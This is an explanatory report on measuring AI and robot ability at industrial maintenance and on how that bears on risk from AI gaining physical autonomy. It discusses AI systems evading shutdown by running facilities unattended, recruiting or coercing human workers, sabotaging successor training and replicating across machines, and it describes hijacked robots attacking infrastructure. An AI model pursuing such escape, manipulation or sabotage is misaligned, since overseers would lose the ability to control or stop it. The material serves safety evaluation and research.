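# Evaluating AI competence at industrial maintenance and physical operations

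## What maintenance work involves and how AI systems carry it out

Industrial maintenance is the work of keeping physical equipment running and restoring it after a failure. Technicians do some of this work on a schedule, inspecting, cleaning, lubricating and replacing worn parts before anything breaks, and the rest in response to faults. *Efficient task and path planning for maintenance automation using a robot system* (Friedrich, Csiszar and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that put maintenance at up to 35% of a machine tool's lifetime cost.

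Language models can read alarms and manuals, reason about causes and draw up a maintenance plan. Robots controlled by neural networks can do some of the manual work. How far either could replace a technician depends on what the job involves, and much of it is not manual.

### The steps of a maintenance job

A maintenance job is a sequence of eight steps: detect the fault, diagnose it, plan the work, isolate the equipment from power and pressure, gain access, repair or replace the part, test the result, and return the equipment to service. Standards bodies divide this sequence slightly differently. Electropedia's *corrective maintenance time* (2024), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers locating, diagnosing and correcting the fault, checking the result, and delays such as the wait for a spare part.

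A failed pump in a data centre's cooling system is one example of a maintenance problem. Servers with liquid cooling pass their heat to a coolant. A coolant distribution unit, a cabinet the size of a large wardrobe, pumps that coolant round a closed loop and transfers the heat to the building's own water. One unit described in a Trane Technologies manual (2025) weighs 1,100 kg in operation, has two main pumps and can move up to 1,300 litres a minute. Larger pumps serve whole buildings. Grundfos (2025), a pump maker, describes a data-centre installation with six pumps on duty and one on standby, each with a 30 kW drive.

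If pump 1 in the cabinet fails, software usually detects it first, because pressure at the pump's outlet drops or the inverter that drives the motor reports an error. Spare equipment then allows time for a repair. According to Vertiv's *CoolChip CDU 600 Operation and Maintenance Guide* (2025), standby pumps start within 75 milliseconds of another unit in the group dropping out and take a further two seconds to reach speed. Neither the detection nor the switch to standby pumps needs AI. Slower faults are harder to catch. In Vertiv's six-monthly checks, a technician inspects the pipework for leaks and listens to the running pump for abnormal noise.

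Diagnosis is harder, since an alarm is only a symptom and sensors break too. Thirty-three entries on Trane's alarm list are sensor failures. Trane gives four possible causes of low or missing flow, none of which a new pump would fix: a defective flow meter, closed isolation valves, wrong control settings and a clogged strainer (the filter that catches debris). Vertiv's *XDU1350 Coolant Distribution Unit Operation and Maintenance Manual* (2025) adds another, a three-phase power supply with its wires in the wrong order, which makes the pump run backward. Telling these causes apart requires knowing the system well enough to predict which readings should change if the pump is at fault. It also requires judgement about where to stop looking. Electropedia's *fault localization* (2015) defines the aim as identifying the faulty item at the level appropriate for maintenance, which for a leaking seal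 could be the seal or the whole pump.

The planner has to check whether a matching pump is in stock and decide how to lift it, which tools the job needs and when to start. Since pump 2 is carrying the load, it may be sensible to wait for a quiet night, though this leaves the servers without a spare pump for longer. A language model could do much of this planning remotely if it had an accurate record of the site.

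Isolating a machine takes little strength but a lot of care. OSHA's *Lockout/Tagout eTool*, an online guide from the US workplace safety regulator, lists six steps in a fixed order: learn what energy the machine holds, shut it down, cut it off from its energy sources, lock or tag each switch and valve in the safe position, release any stored energy, and verify that no energy remains. The last two steps are needed because a technician can't see whether a machine still holds dangerous energy. Turning off the controller on Vertiv's XDU1350 does not cut power to the cabinet, so Vertiv tells technicians to check with a voltmeter. Trane warns that the expansion tank on its unit stays under pressure even when the unit is off. To isolate pump 1 on Trane's unit, a technician sets a software lock so that the pump cannot start, confirms that pump 2 is running, and closes the two valves on pump 1's branch.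 Closing pump 2's valves by mistake would stop the only pump still cooling the servers.

Gaining access means opening the cabinet, draining coolant and moving whatever is in the way. Small details of a unit's history can disrupt this plan. On Vertiv's CoolChip unit, the control panel swings up to expose the filters, unless the installers forgot to remove the bolts that held it during transport. If they forgot, someone has to shut down the whole unit and disconnect its power before reaching the bolts. No sensor detects the bolts, so the technician discovers the problem when the panel won't move.

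The next stage is the replacement. StFX's *Pump Change* (2022), a one-page procedure from a Canadian university's heating plant, has 20 steps, only one of which is to repair or replace the pump. The ten before it cut the power, close and lock three valves, drain the oil and free the pump from its pipes, motor and foundation. These steps depend the most on applying the right amount of force. A pipe union may need a hard pull to loosen and a light touch to start again without crossing the threads. Trane's clamps are lubricated on the threads and then tightened to 22 newton-metres. Reliability Education's *MIL-HDBK-472 Maintainability Prediction*, a summary of a US military handbook for estimating repair times, lists alignment as a separate task after reassembly, because a pump can be bolted firmly in place and still be out of line with its motor.

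Electropedia's *function checkout* (2015) defines testing as verifying that the correction worked "without inducing new faults", which takes more than seeing the pump turn. Trane's instructions for changing a strainer, which opens the same branch of pipe, have the technician restore the coolant pressure and reopen the valves slowly so that trapped air can escape. After a pump change, the technician also checks for leaks and confirms the direction of rotation. To return the pump to service, the technician then releases the software lock while keeping the loop's pressure above its alarm threshold, and reverses every temporary change. Vertiv warns that jumpers, short wires that technicians use to bypass a control during troubleshooting, can override the controls later and damage the equipment if left in place.

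### The parts of a robotic system

A robot that took on this job would need sensors (cameras, joint-position gauges, and perhaps force or touch sensors) and a body with enough reach and strength. The body is no longer the obvious obstacle. According to the specification quoted in *Physical AI on the Shop Floor* (Rezika, 2026), an article for maintenance professionals, Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas has 56 independent joint movements and can carry 30 kg continuously or 50 kg momentarily.

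The *policy* is the program, usually a trained neural network, that turns the robot's observations into movements. Much current research concerns one type, the vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe how developers make one. They start from a model that has already learned from images and text on the web, and train it further on recordings of robots at work, many of them made by people steering the robot by hand. One well-known model, π0, learned from about 10,000 hours of such recordings. In the survey's notation the policy is

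$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t], \qquad A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}].$$

At time $t$ the policy receives an observation $o_t$, made up of camera images $I_t$, an instruction $\ell_t$ such as "loosen the clamp", and the robot's state $q_t$, for instance its joint positions. It returns a chunk $A_t$ of the next $H$ movements. Chunks help because a large model may run only a few times a second, while the robot needs commands tens of times a second.

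Kadam and Parsa note that most of these models act on the present moment alone, with little or no memory of what came before. This matters for the pump because a camera image of a closed cabinet does not show whether the robot has already vented the air. The standard inputs also lack a separate reading from a touch sensor, although some newer models add one. Starting a thread requires precise contact, and *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026), a survey of touch- and force-aware robots, still describes it as a central challenge to connect slow, general reasoning with the fast control that such contact requires.

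A *planning model*, often a language model that also reads images, can supply some of the missing memory. It breaks the job into subtasks and passes them to the policy one at a time. It chooses each subtask $z_t$ from the instruction and the images so far, and the policy chooses movements given $z_t$. For the pump, $z_t$ might be "close the valve above pump 1". The *control interface* is the level at which an AI model commands the robot, and it ranges from motor forces at the bottom to instructions in everyday language at the top. A language model that can pass instructions to a good policy has a much easier task than one that must set joint angles itself.

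The last part is a *remote operator*, who watches through the robot's cameras and can advise it, correct it or take the controls. The operator is easy to overlook because they may be in another building.

### Scripted, teleoperated and autonomous machines

A scripted machine repeats movements that an engineer fixed in advance, while a person controls a teleoperated machine from a distance. *Autonomous Systems* (2018) defines an autonomous machine as one that reaches its goals without human intervention and adapts as its environment varies. A scripted arm can meet the first condition but fail the second. In teleoperation, a person does the adapting. Many systems mix these modes within one job, and Atlas can run either autonomously or under teleoperation, so a video of a robot changing a pump does not by itself show whether the robot was scripted, teleoperated or autonomous.

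*Transfer* is success on objects, sites or tasks that were not in the training data. For example, a robot that learned on Trane's cabinet shows transfer if it can also service Vertiv's. In a *reset*, a person puts the robot or the scene back in order so that work can continue, such as by picking up a dropped bolt between attempts. An *intervention* is any human act that the robot needs to continue or finish, including resets and remote help. Laboratory trials commonly depend on resets, but in a real plant, a dropped bolt stays inside the cabinet until a person or machine retrieves it.

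### Why repair is harder than production or inspection

A production robot works on the same part in the same place thousands of times because engineers arranged the factory that way. An inspection robot moves around the site, so its surroundings vary more, but it touches almost nothing and can retake a bad reading. The difficult part is deciding what an odd reading means, and the robot can leave that to someone else.

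Repair starts with equipment in a condition that nobody planned. Rezika rates inspection rounds as perhaps the best use for today's robots and thinks replacing standard components is increasingly feasible, but says that corrosion, seized fasteners, damaged threads, poor access and undocumented modifications get in the way on old equipment. Rezika calls the article a thought experiment, and it is not based on any trial. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a design study for a very different site, divides the work in a similar way. It assigns routine servicing in space to robots and values human crews for the rest, including failures outside the models, deformed connections, ambiguous leaks and damaged robots. It estimates that at a site with only robots, routine work takes hours to days, while difficult exceptions may last for weeks or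 months.

A single cabinet can need both production-like work and repair. Changing a strainer on schedule, with clean clamps and a known part, is close to production work, but changing a pump that has leaked onto its bolts for a month is repair, even if the written procedure is nearly the same. Research has long favoured the steps before hands-on repair. In a 2017 manuscript, Friedrich and colleagues found extensive work on automated fault diagnosis but a gap in systems that then repair the machine.

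### Five meanings of competence

Competence at maintenance can mean any of five things. *Reliability* is how consistently a machine gets the job right. *Speed* is how long the job takes. *Range* is how many jobs, and variants of each, it can handle. *Independence* is how little human help it needs. *Safety* is how rarely it injures people or damages equipment, including on jobs it finishes.

Speed, independence, reliability and range of tasks can vary separately. The controller that starts a standby pump in 75 milliseconds is fast, needs nobody and presumably works almost every time, but it can do only one task. A teleoperated robot with a skilled operator might be able to change any pump in the building, but it would have no independence. If a robot completes 99 out of 100 pump replacements because a technician stands by to free the seized clamps, the 99% measures the robot and the technician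 together. It gives little support to a claim about self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems that could maintain and expand their own physical basis with no human labour.

How much speed matters depends on the spares. A robot can take three days over the replacement without causing harm as long as pump 2 keeps running, but if pump 2 fails on the second day, the servers lose their cooling. Safety is the easiest of the five to miss in a score. A robot that skipped the voltmeter check would complete as many replacements as a careful one, and slightly faster, until it started one with the power still on.

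Real systems show the same unevenness. *An Overview of Robotic Grippers* (2023) gives fully automated shipping yards as an example of the highest level of autonomy, since they run without human supervision, but they handle standard containers. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) graded 324 newer, more general models against 149 criteria for industrial use, such as safety, real-time control and ease of integration. They assessed published work rather than testing robots, and a language model did much of the grading, with expert judgements as a check. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria, and they tended to do well in one or two areas and poorly in the rest.

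## The danger claims at stake and what current evaluations test

Whether a robot can change a pump matters to a plant's owner because of cost. It matters to people who study catastrophic risk because AI systems still depend on human hands, both to act on the physical world and to keep their own computers running. How much danger would follow from losing that dependence turns on which of four claims is true:

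1. AI helps unskilled people operate robots.
2. AI does physical jobs through a robot without human help.
3. AI keeps a facility running unattended for a stated time.
4. AI sustains and expands its whole supply chain.

The failed pump in the data centre shows how the claims differ. Under claim 1, a language model writes the commands that let an office worker get a robot to close the right valves. Under claim 2, the model replaces the pump through the robot, and nobody steps in to free a seized clamp. Claim 3 requires *unattended operation*, meaning work over a stated period with no human intervention, on site or remote. Over 90 days, for example, the AI system has to deal with everything that breaks, including the robots. Claim 4 adds the factories that make pumps, robots and chips, and the mines and power plants that supply them.

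Evidence for a weaker claim gives little support to a stronger one. Changing one pump doesn't show that an AI can keep a building running for 90 days, and running it for 90 days with a full storeroom doesn't show what happens once the storeroom is empty.

### Which danger goes with which claim

Claim 1 suggests a form of misuse in which a person with bad intentions and no training gains the use of a robot. Anthropic's robot experiments bear mainly on this claim. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, written for RAND, a US research organisation, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) worry most about a different form, in which attackers hijack robots already at work in homes, streets and warehouses. An individual could use a hijacked robot to stalk or extort someone, an organised group could run a terror campaign, and a hostile state or a misaligned AI system could attack infrastructure across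 a country.

In their example of an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, hijacked robots, drones and driverless vehicles carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks, while other hijacked vehicles block the roads and railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and a third of US container capacity passes through it. They add that repairs could be slow, because trained people might be scarce if robots had already taken over much of that work.

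This is a scenario, not a forecast, and no experiment supports it, but it helps show which abilities matter. The attackers must be able to break into many machines, and the captured machines must be able to do harm. Vermeer and colleagues point out that a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do far less damage than a hacked humanoid. The scenario therefore depends on computer hacking and on claim 2, and hardly at all on whether a novice can operate a robot.

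If claim 2 is true, physical harm would also no longer require accomplices. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, argues that most ways an AI system could cause physical harm depend on people, and that the most dangerous actions need several of them to agree. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research lab for the safety of AI in robots, apply the same reasoning to coups. A coup needs soldiers willing to carry it out, and an automated army could cut the number of people who must consent from thousands to a few commanders. Coefficient Giving suggests that even without an army, a system able to attack world leaders, or to run a biology laboratory alone, might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

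Under claim 3, AI systems begin to lose a reason to keep people alive and cooperative. An AI system that harms the people who maintain its hardware shortens the time it can keep running. If its data centre can run unattended, that deterrent weakens for as long as the equipment, grid connection and spare parts last. The danger therefore depends heavily on the length of unattended operation stated in the claim. A weekend is common enough in industry and changes little, but a year would let a system outlast most attempts to shut it down by withholding labour.

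Claim 4 removes the deterrent altogether, which is why it features in arguments about human extinction.

### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, gave the clearest statement of claim 4 in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. She described a *self-sufficient* population of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants and robots it relies on, in which "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" if every human died suddenly.

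To avoid powering down, the AI systems would first need robots to repair and eventually replace their power supply, chips and buildings. Growth would be harder, although they might begin by making their software more efficient so that more copies fit on the same chips. After that they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and put up new buildings and power plants. Over longer periods they would also need to find substitutes for materials that ran short and prepare for rare events such as geomagnetic storms.

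Cotra chose this milestone because AI systems that killed everyone before they could maintain themselves would also destroy themselves. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten.

The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI system might be able to run a power station through robots while people still did the work. If those people died, there might be no robots at the station to take over. Cotra accepts this because she expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of becoming able to. She also expects an awkward period in which people still do odd tasks throughout the supply chain and nobody is sure how replaceable they are.

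### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Later in 2026, in another Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra split the path to full automation into three thresholds. Each depends on what would happen to a sector's output if the people, or the AI systems, disappeared from it. Let $Y$ be output with both present, $Y_{-H}$ output without the people and $Y_{-A}$ output without the AI systems. Her definitions then come to:

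$$\text{adequacy: } Y_{-H} > 0, \qquad \text{parity: } Y_{-H} > Y_{-A}, \qquad \text{supremacy: } Y_{-H} > Y.$$

Farming has not reached adequacy, because tractors and harvesters raise yields enormously but would stand idle if nobody could work on farms. Chess has reached supremacy, because a human partner now only adds delay and expense to a chess program. The losses from removing people and from removing machines need not add up to 100%. Farming without people would produce nothing, and farming without machines would also lose most of its yield.

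Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, meaning chips, chip factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. She thinks AI research is very close to adequacy and would not be shocked if it had already arrived. Parity might follow a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. She argues that the resulting systems could learn new skills from orders of magnitude less data, including how to control robots and manufacture chips. Automating AI production would then mainly require building enough robots and putting AI in enough places.

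Much of her forecast depends on that last step. If automated research produces better software but not systems that learn manual skills quickly, AI production could remain far behind AI research.

Adequacy in AI production is also slightly weaker than self-sufficiency. Suppose an industry without people made one new chip for every ten that wore out. The industry would count as adequate because its output would be above zero, but it would shrink until it stopped. A self-sufficient industry has to replace things at least as fast as they fail, so the speed of repair matters as much as the ability to repair.

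Observers could easily miss the point at which AI systems first reach adequacy, meaning they can only just do the work without people. Cotra notes that nobody would bother to hand research over to AI systems that could only just manage it. Similarly, a power station operator has no reason to send the staff home to find out whether the machines can barely keep the station running. Commercial records are therefore likely to show unattended operation only well after it becomes possible. Detecting it earlier would require a test that deliberately removes the staff.

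### How soon: Cotra against Lee

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in Asterisk magazine, Cotra debates these dates with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and delivery robots. Cotra keeps to her forecast of better than even odds within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years. He gives less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

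Lee's main reason is that physical technology spreads slowly even when it works. Six years earlier, he saw Starship's delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company has grown since, but its robots are not everywhere. He expects humanoids to spread even more slowly. Their hands lack the touch sensing and fine control of human hands, and a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is not worth buying. Even with a good prototype, he thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to build the hundred million or billion cheap, repairable robots needed to replace people.

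Lee also expects most companies to stop short of full automation. A specialised machine can often do 95% to 99% of a job for less than a humanoid would cost, with a person to carry parts to it or fix it when it breaks. Much knowledge about industry also isn't written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

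Cotra replies that the main shortage is of AI that can control robots well, rather than of robots. Manufacturers already build thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids, which would become useful with better AI. She is less worried about unwritten knowledge, because companies have a strong financial motive to train AI systems on it, particularly while chip factories can't keep up with demand. Future systems might also read the textbooks, do a new job badly at first and improve by trial and error. She also describes a route without humanoids, in which very intelligent systems direct laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that replicate themselves. She and Lee disagree about how fast that could happen, and no maintenance test could resolve their disagreement.

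Production figures don't yet clearly support either side. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, humanoid production is growing faster than that of many products at a comparable stage. But the numbers are tiny, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing, since few humanoids can do much useful work. As for the AI that controls robots, Coefficient Giving cites an Epoch AI finding that the largest models for robotic manipulation are trained with roughly 1% of the computing power used for leading models in other fields, apparently because data is scarce. This gives Cotra's view some support, since more computing power is available if the data arrives.

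Lee's point about repair deserves more weight than his point about delivery robots. By his own account he can't say exactly why Starship grew slowly, and thin profits seem to be part of the answer. Thin profits would slow the rollout that Cotra's milestone requires. They would not stop a government, or an AI system with money, from building one unattended facility at a loss. Repair is different because it limits even a builder who ignores cost. Suppose each robot works for $M$ hours between failures and each repair takes $R$ hours of robot labour. The share of the fleet's labour left for other work is

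$$1 - \frac{R}{M}.$$

If robots run for 100 hours between failures and each repair takes 10 hours of robot labor, they have 90% of their time left for the plant, but if each repair takes 100 hours, they have none left, however cheap the robots are. This ratio of repair time to time between failures leaves out spare parts, which a single site can store but a self-sufficient robot population would have to make.

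Lee and Cotra both say what would change their minds. Lee would watch the number of humanoid robots, and especially their cost and repairability. Cotra wants a graph of improvement in robotic hands, and says stagnation in general-purpose robotics would push back her dates for the robot route. She also wants a map of the whole AI supply chain that counts the people it still needs. She guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people.

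### The hired-hands objection

The count matters because an AI system may not need robots if it can hire, persuade or threaten people into doing the work. Cotra herself grants that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and stay in control while people still did key physical tasks. Lee thinks an AI system could direct a whole society of people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

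Persuasion has some precedent. Coefficient Giving points to people who came to believe that an AI system was sentient and tried to carry out what they took to be its wishes. These cases show that a few individuals will act for an AI system, but not that one could recruit and keep an industrial workforce.

An AI system might get further by hiring workers, because they may not know who their employer is. A technician who replaces a pump normally acts on a work order and may never meet the person who issued it. If an AI system wrote the order and paid the invoice, the technician would have no obvious reason to refuse. The need for human labour is therefore a weaker safeguard for ordinary jobs than for jobs that look suspicious, such as wiring up an unregistered data centre or ignoring an instruction to shut one down.

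The number of people involved, and where they have to be, limits all three methods. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile. If an AI system needs its ore, someone has to be at that mine to do the 1% of the work that robots can't. He thinks such cases across the economy would add up to far more than thousands of people. Cotra thinks it's plausible that millions of robots could sustain an AI population with the help of only thousands of people. The disagreement matters for security because a few hundred workers might all be paid, deceived or coerced, while millions can notice what is happening, talk to one another and stop working.

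The objection shows that "AI can't get this job done" doesn't follow from "robots can't do this job". To conclude from a failed robot test that an AI system poses no physical danger, an evaluator would also need reason to think that the system couldn't recruit people to do the work. The objection doesn't make claims 2 to 4 true, however, since a hired technician is still a human intervention.

It also means that, between full dependence on people and full self-sufficiency, the useful thing to measure is how many people an AI system needs, with what skills and for how long. A robot that cuts a site's staff from 50 to 2 does not make claim 3 any truer, because the site still needs people, but an AI system would then have to bribe only two people. Extinction is the exception, because an AI system that still needed even a small workforce could not keep operating after everyone died.

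### Early tests of autonomy

Developers use *dangerous-capability evaluations* to judge when a model needs stronger safeguards. These evaluations test whether an AI system can do something that would make severe harm possible. Early evaluations of autonomy dealt with computers. Researchers at the group that became METR proposed a threshold called *autonomous replication and adaptation*. A system would meet it if it could start with a server, internet access, some money and a copy of its own program, then earn enough to rent more computers, install copies of itself on them and cope with changes such as a website closing. Their sample tasks included opening a cloud-computing account, stealing a password by email and hiring a gig worker to help get past tests designed to block bots.

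METR's 2024 protocol turned autonomy into a number. It sorted tasks into seven bands by how long a person would need, with band $k$ (from 0 to 6) covering tasks of $4^k$ to $4^{k+1}$ minutes. An evaluator averages the model's success rate $p_k$ within each band, then computes a time horizon in hours:

$$H = \frac{4^{\,p_0 + p_1 + \dots + p_6}}{60}.$$

A model with success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% in the five shortest bands, and zero in the longer ones, has a sum of 3.34 and a horizon of about 1.7 hours. METR treated a horizon below one hour as a conservative sign that substantial catastrophic risk was unlikely. The protocol also required *elicitation*, which means getting a system's best performance through training, prompts and tools, because a careless test can make a capable model look weak. In a physical test, elicitation would have to include the equipment, since a model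 might fail to change a pump only because the evaluators gave it a poor gripper.

These tests barely address claims 2 to 4. Replication in them meant copying software onto rented machines whose cooling and power other people maintained. METR also counted getting help by hiring or manipulating people as part of a model's autonomy. That is a sensible way to measure danger, given the hired-hands objection, but a high score doesn't show whether the model could work without people.

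Anthropic built its first safety policy, in 2023, partly around autonomous replication. In October 2024 it downgraded the replication threshold to a checkpoint, which would prompt further evaluation but not automatically require stronger safeguards. It also added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that researchers have since prototyped digital replication by building a computer virus that runs AI models on the machines it infects to work out how to infect more.

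### What company thresholds cover now

Neither Anthropic's policy of July 2026 nor OpenAI's framework of April 2025 sets a threshold for physical autonomy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest. It has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research and development. The research threshold covers fields where fast progress could upset international security, including energy and robotics. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, because it considers this easier to assess and probably better suited to AI's current strengths. Even an evaluation of robotics research would not measure competence at industrial maintenance, because designing a better robot is a different skill from using one to keep a plant running.

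A model meets the AI research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the overall rate of AI progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is a plausible main cause and further acceleration is likely. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November in which Anthropic says it has met this threshold. Anthropic bases that judgement on expected future models and its rate of progress, not on current models. If Cotra is right that automated research leads to physical skill, meeting the threshold is an early warning for claims 3 and 4. It doesn't measure either claim, because a company could automate its whole research staff while people still changed every pump in its data centres.

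Anthropic's misalignment threshold concerns sabotage. The company sees the nearest opportunity for this inside AI companies, where AI systems could influence the training of their successors. An AI system could carry out this kind of sabotage without any physical action. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, treats misalignment in high-stakes settings as its first autonomy threat. It examines whether models have strong covert capabilities and how well the company monitors their internal use.

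OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets High and Critical thresholds, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the change, notes that the company had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document relating its practices to Californian law and the EU's code of practice, and said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). In the scenario where attackers hijack robots, the cybersecurity category covers the break-in, but no category covers what an AI system could do with the robots afterwards.

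Rules for robots themselves do not fill the gap. Alt and colleagues say existing safety standards deal with immediate harm from impacts, such as a collision forceful enough to injure someone. Meeting those standards therefore doesn't indicate whether a robot can turn a valve or run a power station alone.

There is a reasonable case for leaving physical autonomy out for now, because automated research may well come first and an attempt at claim 4 would require many robots, which are harder to hide than software. The case is weaker for claims 2 and 3, where one well-equipped site might be enough. Coefficient Giving lists when "dangerous physical autonomy" becomes feasible, and which components it would need, as open questions. At present, people who count AI's dependence on human labour as a safeguard are mostly assuming that the dependence will last.

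Measuring it would be hard. Alt and colleagues expect advanced models to recognise simulations as tests, which could change their behaviour, while realistic physical trials are expensive and some dangerous situations are unethical to recreate. A threshold would also need two kinds of evidence. *Rule-in evidence* shows that a capability is present, and one clean demonstration may be enough. *Rule-out evidence* must show that a capability is absent, so it has to withstand the objection that better robots, better prompts or a longer trial would have changed the result.

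Companies already struggle to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, even for work done entirely on computers. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that confidently ruling out its AI research threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. Evidence about physical operations takes longer to gather, because evaluators can repeat a software test thousands of times overnight, while a single trial of an unattended plant can take 90 days.

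## How much testing a reliability claim needs

Suppose a robot changes ten pumps without a mistake. A robot that fails one job in five would still have about an 11% chance of doing the same, so ten successes are weak evidence that the eleventh job will succeed. To judge a reliability claim, an evaluator needs a lower bound, which is the lowest true success rate that could plausibly have produced the record.

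### Success rates from a small number of trials

If a robot's true success rate is $p$ and its trials are independent, it has a probability $p^n$ of succeeding $n$ times in a row. The 95% lower bound is the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$p_L = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

At 95% confidence, ten successes in ten trials support a claim of only 74% reliability, and a claim of 99.9% needs about 2,995 trials without a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reaches the same number for tests of harmful answers from language models. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a shortcut for estimating the risk of a complication they have never seen. After $n$ operations without one, where $n$ is above 30, the risk could still be as high as $3/n$.

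Two-sided intervals give slightly different figures. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses a common formula that puts the true success rate between 72% and 100% after ten successes in ten trials, and between 60% and 98% after nine.

Total testing time depends on how long each trial takes. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026), each tabletop trial took about a minute, including setup for the next one. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that a pump change takes four hours and that one robot works around the clock.

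| Trials without a failure | 95% lower bound | Time at 1 minute each | Time at 4 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 10 minutes | 40 hours |
| 100 | 97% | 1.7 hours | 17 days |
| 299 | 99% | 5 hours | 50 days |
| 2,995 | 99.9% | 50 hours | 499 days |

Good robots can also fail this test. A robot with a true success rate of exactly 99.9% has only a 5% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it could fail no more than about once in 28,000 jobs. The evaluator could allow one failure, but the test would then need about 4,740 trials.

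### Jobs with many steps

A job succeeds only if all its steps do. If each of $k$ steps succeeds with probability $s$, independently of the others, the job succeeds with probability $s^k$. A ten-step job succeeds 60% of the time if each step has a 95% chance of success, and 90% of the time if each has a 99% chance. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which describes a simulator for industrial robots, applies the same arithmetic to a run of jobs in which nobody resets the scene. A robot that succeeds at 95% of single jobs completes 20 in a row only 36% of the time, and one that succeeds at 99% does so 82% of the time.

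For a ten-step job to succeed 99% of the time, each step must succeed 99.9% of the time. Showing this for each step separately would take 2,995 trials per step without a failure, or nearly 30,000 in total. Testing the whole job would take only 299 trials without a failure. It would also reveal problems that arise between steps, such as a clamp that passes its own check after the robot tightens it but leaks once the pressure returns.

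Robots can do better than this arithmetic predicts if they notice their mistakes. Suppose a robot detects 80% of its failed steps and retries each of those once, again with a 95% chance of success. Its success rate rises to 98.8% per step, and from 60% to 89% for the ten-step job. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the second try is independent of the first. In practice, *HolidayFactory 1.0* points out, naive retries often repeat the same mistake. An early error can also make every later step harder, as when a robot cross-threads a bolt and then tries to tighten it.

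### Trials at the same site

Trials at one site share the same lighting, floor, pump model and installer. If the robot can handle one pump there, it can probably handle the next, so the second trial adds less information than the first. Statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*:

$$D = 1 + (m-1)r, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{D}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of trials per site and $r$ is the correlation between the results of two trials at the same site. The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent trials that would give about as much information. Suppose 3,000 trials are spread evenly over 30 sites, with a correlation of only 0.05. The design effect is $1 + 99 \times 0.05 = 5.95$, so the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 500 independent trials. If none of them failed, they would support a reliability claim of roughly 99.4% instead of 99.9%.

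More trials at the same 30 sites would hardly help, because as $m$ grows, the effective sample size approaches a limit of 600, the number of sites divided by $r$. Spreading the original 3,000 trials over 300 sites would give an effective sample size of about 2,070.

The more strongly records within a group are correlated, the less evidence they provide. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied research, gives an example in which 600 records, in groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.60, are worth about 48 independent ones. By the same reasoning, evaluators who want to show that a robot can handle pumps it has never seen learn more from testing it on many different pumps than from testing it many times on a few.

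Small changes in a test setup can have a large effect on results. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tested four models on a real robot arm that moved objects between bins. Swapping the positions of a camera and a bin changed one model's completion rate by 22 percentage points, more than the gap between the two best models. A laboratory could have run thousands of trials in one arrangement without finding this effect.

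Kaur warns that the effective sample size is only a rough guide when there are few or no failures, and recommends modeling the correlation directly. If every trial succeeded, the results contain no information about $r$, so the evaluator has to estimate it from other tests or assume a value. A claim of 99.9% reliability based on a few sites therefore depends heavily on an assumption the evaluator can't check against the test results.

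### Getting more from fewer trials

Robot researchers usually run far fewer trials than these formulas require. Arkhangelskiy reviewed 13 papers on vision-language-action models and found that they typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition and that none reported confidence intervals. Estimating one success rate to within five percentage points takes about 380 trials. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, puts the margin of error after ten trials at about 30 percentage points either way for a robot that succeeds half the time, and recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task.

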